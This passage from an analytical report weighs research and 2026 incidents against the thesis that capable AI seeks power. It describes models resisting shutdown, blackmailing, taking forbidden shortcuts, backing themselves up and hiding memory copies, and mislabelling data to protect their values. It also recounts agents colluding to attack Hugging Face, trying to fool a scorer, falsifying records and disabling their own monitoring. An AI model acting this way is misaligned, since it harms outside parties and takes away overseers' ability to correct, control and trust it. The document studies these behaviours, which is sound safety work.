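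Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test and read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. They used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight away. Gemini did this 7% of the time without any instruction about shutdown, and 84% of the time when warned that it should allow a shutdown. In many of the remaining cases, Gemini wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and that complying meant requesting the next problem, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. It still did so when they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

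The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. In its follow-up, Palisade found that clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not always eliminate it. The two results are compatible, because the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than theirs. But even if the AI has no wish to survive, its principal has a problem if the off switch works only when the instructions are worded exactly right.

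In another trial, the shutdown order came after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. This counts heavily against a general drive to survive, but not against instrumental convergence. The thesis predicts resistance when shutdown would prevent something the agent is trying to do, which is roughly the pattern in these tests. The coffee robot, for example, has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. The reanalysis shows that the resistance was weak, since one clear sentence could overcome it.

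People who accept these results still disagree about how reassuring they are. Some think that if principals can set an AI's goal for each task in ordinary words, they can set limits the same way, and that the danger lies in long-term goals that no prompt controls. Others think the AI will find the same reasons to resist oversight in every task, and that its principals can rule out only the means they have thought of. For example, an instruction that protects the off switch may not stop the freight AI from giving the board false reasons not to use the switch.

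Thorstad adds that resistance in this task harmed nobody, and that most of it came from Grok 4. Resisting shutdown during a maths test is very different from refusing to stop while causing a disaster. The results are more relevant to a company's everyday control over its AI, which may treat a shutdown as just another interruption.

### One model at sixteen stages of training

If training an AI to get results also teaches it to seek power, signs of this should appear as training proceeds. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks used to test for such signs in what models write. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second AI model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

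*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested sixteen successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think on these tasks. OLMo-3-7B-Think is a small model whose developers released copies from different stages of its training. It learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding.

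| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level. Of the 19 tasks that produced the behaviour after the first stage, only six still did in the final model, while three others had begun to. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

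The peak at step 200 is less certain than the fall, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that step, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether the tasks' wording explained the pattern, since 41 of the 76 tasks described the behaviour in openly harmful terms. Framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and the fall was unchanged after they removed the effect of harmful wording that they could detect.

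This result is good evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues think the training may have narrowed the model's answers towards the kind of reasoning that earned reward. But the training used maths and coding problems, which end quickly and offer nothing to gain from controlling anyone, so the result tells us little about training on long tasks, where controlling people might help. The tests also measure what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

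### Forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a test to separate the reasons for such behaviour. They gave ten models seven routine jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a computer shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, and a program checked whether the model had used it.

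Models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every job in eight versions, changing one thing at a time. With ten models, seven jobs and three repetitions, each version had 210 runs, and their results imply the following counts:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids a useful shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
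| Somebody is monitoring the work | 6 |
| The policy is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, and the AI's existence is at stake | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

The models took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, which is good evidence that they took it as a means to an end. Dramatic language had almost no effect. If the models had been acting out stories about desperate machines, we would expect a threat to their existence to affect their behavior more than a blocked official route.

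Even when the official route was blocked, the models did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In one budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved another team's credits. In a follow-up, the researchers tested ways to prevent such shortcuts with the two Gemini models. With the official route blocked, these models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to four of 18 when the researchers repeated the policy, stated the limit in the prompt or gave the models an approved way to report the obstacle. The freight AI had less reason to forge a director's approval when it could ask for permission, and an approved way to report a problem seems to have helped these models similarly.

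However, the two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, though a model with a 1% chance of taking one in each run would still have about an 18% chance of showing none. The jobs had different objectives, which is some evidence of convergence across goals, but they were all office tasks. The shortcuts usually gave a model no power beyond what its job required.

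Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system for ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 steps per task. They counted anything a model did, beyond what the task needed, to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist termination. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of the total. After a statistical correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to about 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often misunderstood its instructions and began work that nobody had assigned. When the researchers openly told this model to seek power, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates were not due to the judge missing obvious cases.

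A threat of termination did not raise the average. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks in the ordinary version and 7 of 700 when the model was told it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier failures when its pass rate was too low, and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above 70%. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model mostly pursued it by improving its work.

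Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert that told them to abandon their work and included a code given in their opening instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, reasoning that an attacker might have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message instead. These refusals are weak evidence of a wish to stay in control, since attackers do send false instructions, but better evidence that an override can fail even when the principal uses the agreed code. Grok 4 treated the alerts as attempts to manipulate it, and did so twice as often when it was also threatened with termination, which is harder to explain as caution alone.

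### Newer models and new scenarios

The leading models no longer blackmail at rates near 80% or 96%. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to broader training, including practice at advising people on ethical dilemmas and, in some experiments, stories about well-behaved AI.

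A model can also score zero because it has learned to pass that particular test. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations similar to those in three tests, and its average rate of misbehavior on them fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values reduced the rate to about 3%. Training the model to give people thoughtful advice worked as well with about 1/28 as much data, and the improvement carried over better to unrelated tests. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the blackmail test, scored close to zero on that test but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

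Models' awareness of being tested may hide some of their remaining tendency to blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. That is still far below the 2025 rates, but it means some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

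Lynch and colleagues also searched for new scenarios in which 2026 models misbehave. In one, managers had overruled an AI research assistant's objection to an experiment on another AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs, although several intervened openly without permission. In a different simulation, Gemini had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully, but it began by backing itself up. Later, after its operator asked it to remove a public copy of its memory, it kept a secret one.

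In one experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that developers would use this label to train future models out of such refusals, but only 3% of the time when told that they would train against the "compliant" label instead. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the effect the model expected the label to have.

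This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, except that the models were often protecting the values of future Claude models in general. In some of its reasoning, though, Opus 4.8 described the effect as a change to its own development. When Lynch and colleagues let it decline to give a label, it still gave the wrong label 17% of the time. But this does not show that agents with other goals would do the same. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to endorse, and models from other companies gave the wrong label in only about 1–14% of cases. A fairer test would use each model's strongest values.

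The laboratories' own reports do not show a steady trend either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports its safety tests, describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and internal signals indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 took risky actions on its own initiative less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but openly discussed being tested much more. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

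OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication, to stress that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A low rate of misbehaviour in tests of such a model is weaker evidence of reliability than the same rate from a 2025 model.

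Business simulations give more direct evidence about power over others. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but that Fable 5 behaved more like the earlier ones again. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer to control prices. The model sought this control because it was good for business, though it sought it over rivals and not its principals.

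### Role-play, test awareness and persistence

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 blackmailed people mainly because its safety training consisted mostly of conversations and had not prepared it to act as an agent. They think that in a dramatic situation it fell back on what ordinary text had taught it about how an AI in such a story would behave. They found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Role-play could also explain why models blackmailed to stop a successor with the same goals, since a character in a story may fear death whatever its goals are. A model playing a blackmailer can still do harm if it controls a real email account. But if the model was role-playing, its behaviour would depend on how much a situation resembled a story rather than on how useful power was, so the blackmail results give the thesis less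 support than their high rates would otherwise give it.

Role-play poorly explains the results of *Instrumental Choices*, in which usefulness affected the models' behaviour but drama didn't. Test awareness doesn't explain them well either. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly recognised a test, and the model took the shortcut in one of them. Awareness can make behaviour better or worse. It seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated the shutdown message as a puzzle to solve. Awareness is also hard to measure, because models can recognise a test without saying so.

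Persistence is the explanation that best fits the results of the office tests. Of the 83 shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm from the record as serving the job, 74 came after the model had tried the official route. In *SysAdmin*, models that needed 16 to 20 steps for a task showed power-seeking 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for those that finished in five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast gave up early on hard tasks and had a rate of zero. This explanation only partly competes with instrumental convergence, because an agent that keeps trying until something works will sometimes succeed by using a power it wasn't supposed to have. But persistence wouldn't lead it to collect power that its present task doesn't need, and the tests found little of that.

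The evidence on whether more capable models show more of this behaviour is mixed. The three most capable models resisted shutdown most in Palisade's test, but GPT-5 stopped when told to, and two of the strongest models in *Instrumental Choices* took no shortcuts. Developers have been training newer models against this kind of behaviour while making them more capable, so we can't infer from falling rates what greater capability would do by itself. The falling rates do show that developers can reduce the behaviours they test for, which supports Thorstad's optimism about training more than the idea that nearly any capable agent will seek power.

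Nearly all of these tests are also short. Azarm and colleagues point out that ten tasks in a row may not give a model enough time for power to become useful, and they suggest tests that last days or weeks. A freight AI with two years to open depots would have much more to gain from controlling its board than a model with 25 steps to repair a server.

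## What the incidents of 2026 show about motives

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had not designed the situation to tempt them to misbehave. Many of the agents worked for days, whereas most tests of blackmail and power-seeking end after a few dozen steps. The incident is therefore some of the best evidence so far about what capable agents do when they have time and an opportunity.

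### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began in training. In May, agents that were meant to work alone started leaving each other notes on a shared service that supplied their software. An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled a later security alert did not realise what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, which also erased the notes.

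On 7 July, OpenAI began new tests with tens of thousands of agents. The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task started another message board to ask for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Many stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. A security alert led the company to investigate.

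The test asked each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the hidden data without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed on the first night.

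### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents acted as they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the reasoning.

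Their agreement with OpenAI left out the earlier incidents in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also left out how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their report is therefore much more informative about what the agents wrote when they joined the attack than about where their motives came from.

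Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their conclusions about motives are therefore less certain than their counts of agents and messages.

### Why the agents joined

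GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing each to have several motives. It found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, 66 sought shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 sought to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these results closely.

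OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters because an agent that learns to fool the scorer can influence how its principals judge all its work, while stealing an answer is cheating on only one task. The investigators' version seems better supported, since the agents could already produce the answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

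Agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. One agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of them did.

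The agents also began to treat each other as principals. In an example from OpenAI, an agent decided that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, which may explain why they accepted such orders so readily. OpenAI lost some of its authority over the first agent even though that agent had not tried to escape its control.

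### The part played by persistence

OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. *Instrumental Choices* found something similar on a small scale in its office tests, where models took forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official route was blocked.

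Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents had been "trained to be very persistent" (Patel, 2026). OpenAI considers persistence essential for solving hard problems, but says that it can amplify misalignment. Its training had also rewarded some forms of persistence. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools didn't allow it to. It took full control of its machine, changed the time and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

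These findings help explain how the agents came to look for access whenever they got stuck, but they don't show whether an agent did so because it expected to use the access or out of habit.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, long periods of work and messages from other agents. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers use. But the conditions behind the incident are not very unusual. A freight AI would sometimes get impossible instructions, work for months and deal with other companies' AI agents every day.

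### Bostrom's list and the record

Bostrom expected agents with many different final goals to acquire resources, improve their technology and cognition, and protect themselves and their goals. The following table lists these aims, along with control over principals, and what the two accounts document about each.

| Possible aim | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and access | Agents gathered credentials, internet access and administrator rights | They would have wanted access even without a task |
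| Technology and cognition | They built shared tools, pooled their notes and divided up the work | They wanted to become more capable in general |
| Survival | Some risked or ended their own runs to help others | They would have accepted an order to shut down |
| Keeping their goals | They adopted goals from each other | They would have accepted retraining |
| Control over principals | They tried to deceive the scorer and falsify their own records | They wanted power over the people who ran the test |

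The agents' pursuit of access is the closest match to instrumental convergence. They often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something useful. OpenAI adds that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to seek whatever might be useful to the group. The models in the office tests did very little of this. At least one important agent in the Hugging Face attack, which had assigned a large share of the work on the board, still cared whether access would be useful. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs in the test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

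The agents treated their own survival in almost the reverse of the way a simple reading of the thesis predicts. Agents ran experiments on the scorer that could crash or end their own runs, and shared the results. One had a large budget left but agreed to finish early, reasoning that its own chance of passing was probably close to zero. Another tried to delay, then agreed after being told that the information would help hundreds of others. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time.

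That handover fits Bostrom's view that a software agent can put its goal ahead of any one copy of itself. Helping agents with different tasks fits less well, unless the helper cared about the group or had nothing left to lose. A less generous agent set up a way to interfere with the scoring, then removed it before submitting its work. It had estimated that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own result in more than 20%.

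The incidents don't show how the agents would have responded to an order to shut down. Those that stopped on 12 July apparently had no warning, and so no chance to resist. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents decided to wait and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across their full set of transcripts, but did not search specifically for resistance to shutdown or retraining. The lack of documented resistance is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

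There is better evidence that the agents did little to protect their goals from change. One agent noted that the group had "diverged" from the original challenge, but it continued anyway. Agents that easily adopt each other's goals are unlike the agent in Bostrom's argument. This may not reassure their principals, who want an agent to keep the goal they gave it.

Whether the agents sought control over people depends on what counts as control. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small tests of the method. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they thought about the automated scorer and rarely considered how to avoid detection by humans. But people would have read the same transcripts. If the freight AI falsified its monthly report to satisfy an auditing program, it would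 mislead the directors too, even if it had never thought about them. The agents weakened OpenAI's ability to understand and limit them, but we have no good evidence that they meant to.

Even the evidence about access gives the convergence thesis only limited support, because nearly all these agents were trying to pass the same kind of test. They were not just obeying the prompt, since the instructions had told them to use only the specified flaw. But we can't tell whether agents with other goals, such as saving fuel or answering complaints, would have done the same.

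### Two disclosures in October

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but the report suggests that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that tend to keep going when they meet a restriction.

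On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one agent then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation. These cases are closer than the July attack to the claim that capable AI tends to seek control over its principals, because monitoring is one way a principal keeps control.

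### Warning, poor theory or stubbornness

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning and says there may not be another before it is too late. She had expected a few agents to steal answers, and was surprised by the scale of the agents' cooperation, their sacrifices for each other and their efforts to falsify records. Her personal feeling, which is not a finding of the investigation, is that the incident is "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

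The agents' cooperation is a good reason to take her seriously. Carlsmith hoped that AI systems would make it harder for any one of them to take over, partly by watching each other for misbehaviour. In July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, and none of the others reported it. But most of the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, and Carlsmith's safeguard was always weakest among agents that similar.

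Her estimate of the distance to a takeover is harder to assess, because there is no agreed scale. The agents showed much of the skill and coordination that a takeover would require, but they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the record shows that they had plans for afterwards. They also badly misjudged their situation, since even complete success against the scorer could not have improved the results they could already get. In November, Taylor described a similar danger, in which models competently carry out dangerous actions as part of a plan that cannot work.

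Arepo thinks people have relied too much on instrumental convergence to explain the attack, and wants to replace it with a framework based more closely on evidence. The record partly supports this view. The instrumental convergence thesis predicted well that agents would seek access, but it gave little reason to expect them to sacrifice their own runs or adopt each other's goals. Someone who knew that training had rewarded persistence, probing and teamwork could have made a more accurate prediction without using the thesis.

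A defender of the thesis can answer that training rewarded probing because probing worked. The agent that took control of its machine to change the time on a post was rewarded because control helped it do the task. If access helps with many tasks, training on many tasks will tend to reinforce seeking access, whether or not the agent ever reasons about power in general. This seems to be the most plausible role for convergence in the incident. If so, the outcome also depends on what developers reward, and a developer that reliably withheld reward for unauthorised access might avoid much of the problem.

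OpenAI suggested that the October cases were benign over-persistence, but it did not describe the July attack as benign. Persistence best explains when the July agents misbehaved, but a persistent agent can still want power as a means. "Benign" is also hard to reconcile with the false denial. An agent that weakened its monitoring only to finish a job would have no obvious reason to lie about it later, though it might have misremembered or misunderstood what it had done.

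Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one circumstance at a time:

- They could offer stuck agents access that is plainly useless for the task. An agent with a habit of probing would probably take it anyway, while an agent that wanted access only as a means would leave it alone.
- They could offer useful access to agents with very different goals. If only agents facing a scorer took it, the cause would be something narrower than convergence, such as a learned habit of cheating on tests.
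- They could see what agents do with their access after finishing a task. Persistence gives an agent no reason to keep gathering access once it has succeeded, but a longer-term goal might.
- They could warn agents of a coming shutdown or retraining, and compare those that had finished their work with those that had not. Resistance only from the second group would suggest that the agents valued their work and not survival itself.

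OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely. If the trained models almost never search for access, even on unfamiliar tasks, the over-persistence explanation will be much stronger. Cotra's worry will be harder to dismiss if they learn to stop only on tasks like those in training.

The transcripts from 13 to 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, may contain some of the most useful evidence, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine that period. The agents may still have been looking for a way to pass the test. If they were instead trying to keep themselves running or to stop OpenAI from interfering, the case that capable AI seeks power over its principals would be considerably stronger.

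## Fiction as illustration and as training material

Writers imagined machines that turned against their owners long before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. These stories still affect how people picture the risk, and language models learn from them. Four well-known works illustrate different parts of the argument, and one illustrates nearly all of it.

### Four machines that stop serving

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers that a factory sells as cheap labour and governments use as soldiers. A scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people, and they come to resent their position. One of their leaders, Radius, wants to be the master of human beings. The robots kill everyone except one man. The play illustrates Divergence, because the robots end up with goals that the factory never meant to give them, but not Convergence,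 because Radius wants power for its own sake. The revolt also works against the robots' survival, since they wear out after about twenty years and have killed the only people who knew how to make more.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids have a directive to serve and obey, and to guard men from harm. Almost anything people do might harm them, so the humanoids take over all the work, forbid risky pastimes and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor made the directive impossible for humans to alter, and he fails when he tries to destroy the distant machine that runs them. This story comes closest to the full argument. The humanoids want control only as a means of protecting people, and they have to take it from those same people. Their goal differs only slightly from their inventor's, since they pursue what he wrote down, which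 was not quite what he wanted.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) is mainly about opportunity, because the computer seizes control using power its government had already given it. The American government puts Colossus in command of its nuclear missiles and seals it in so that nobody, including the government, can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines start exchanging information. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles to force the governments to restore it. The machines then join together and take command of the world.

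William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) illustrates goal-directedness. Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich family's company, wants to escape its legal and technical limits and merge with the family's other AI. It needs people's help, so it has surgeons repair a hacker's damaged nerves and plant sacs of poison that will undo the repair unless he finishes the job. Using people this way is instrumental to the merger, which is closer to a final goal because one of the family's founders gave Wintermute the wish to merge.

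In both *Colossus* and *Neuromancer*, the AIs merge with each other. Neither novel gives an AI a reason to merge with its owners, an idea that has come mostly from people.

### Why a story is not evidence

Čapek chose to have his robots kill nearly everyone. He could have had them strike for shorter hours instead, so the story isn't evidence of what artificial workers would do. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. They treated the films more like historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though few believed the films were prophecies.

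Writers also choose outcomes partly to suit the plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. That might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky thinks correcting for this bias is not enough, because a novelist has to pick one version of each detail and can't express uncertainty about it. He demonstrates with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.

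Each detail a writer adds makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true. Suppose a freight company's AI learns that the board plans to replace it, finds a way to forge approvals, decides to use it, escapes notice, and keeps control once the directors find out. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of coming true. A sixth step with the same chance would reduce that to 26%.

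People often judge a scenario to be more likely when it has more detail. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations, and another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries then to suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't happen without a suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

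By the same arithmetic, sceptics can't show that takeover is improbable just by showing that one takeover story is. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to takeover, each with a 3% chance, the total probability would be 30%.

Yudkowsky thinks familiar stories do the most harm by stopping people from thinking for themselves. Someone who starts with *The Matrix* will ask who would win a war between people and machines, and may never ask what kinds of mind engineers could build. He caught himself doing something similar. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

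A story that turns out to be accurate is not much better as evidence. With so many stories, one was bound to come fairly close, and readers had no way to know in advance which one. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) scored famous works on how well they anticipated the way AI developed. Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first, with 8.5 out of 10 for how people would sell and use AI, but only 4.7 for what it would be able to do.

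Real experiments can also turn into stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human worker online and claimed to have a vision impairment. Amanda Gefter cites transcripts of the experiment in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) and calls this account "wildly misleading". Judging such an account requires knowing what the researchers told the model to do, which a storyteller has reason to leave out.

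### What an invented case can do

Wei Dai replied to Yudkowsky in a 2010 post, *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. He agreed that fiction provides little evidence but argued that it can provide insight, for example by suggesting a possibility that the reader had never considered but should give some weight. Unlike a perfect reasoner, people can't think of everything, so a story can improve their judgement without telling them new facts.

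"With Folded Hands" shows that a machine could sincerely want to protect people and still take away their freedom. The humanoids are imaginary, but the story describes them doing both without contradiction, which is enough to show that the two are compatible. Similarly, *Colossus* shows that the plan to switch off any AI that misbehaves assumes its builders will have kept a switch.

An old story can also make a mechanism easier to follow. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) compares AI agents to the genies of folklore. In one example, an agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The comparison helps readers who know tales about badly worded wishes see the problem, but the evidence is the gym booking.

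The most famous invented example in the subject is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003. It is a superintelligent machine whose overriding goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A reader of Dai's post contrasted it with *The Terminator* because a thought experiment is meant to explore what could happen, rather than to entertain as a film is.

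In the paperclip thought experiment, the machine takes over because its goal has no limit, it gives no weight to anything else, and it is able to win. Anyone can list these assumptions and change them. If the machine had a strong enough aversion to overriding people, or a poor enough chance of success, it would not try to take over. The thought experiment shows that a goal which mentions neither power nor people can be enough to make an agent take over. It does not show that training would produce an AI with such a goal, and the image of a planet covered in paperclips is not evidence that it would.

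The same caution applies to the freight AI example. The strength of the AI's dislike of overriding the board and its chance of getting away with a forgery are both invented, with values chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The example helps show how a decision depends on these two quantities, but it isn't evidence of how large they are in any real system.

Scenarios fall between novels and forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows an imaginary company's AI systems through a few years of rapid progress. One of them, Agent-4, is assigned to build its successor and tries to align the successor with itself instead of with the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity, and in the other, people keep control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, also includes a takeover story about an AI called Sable.

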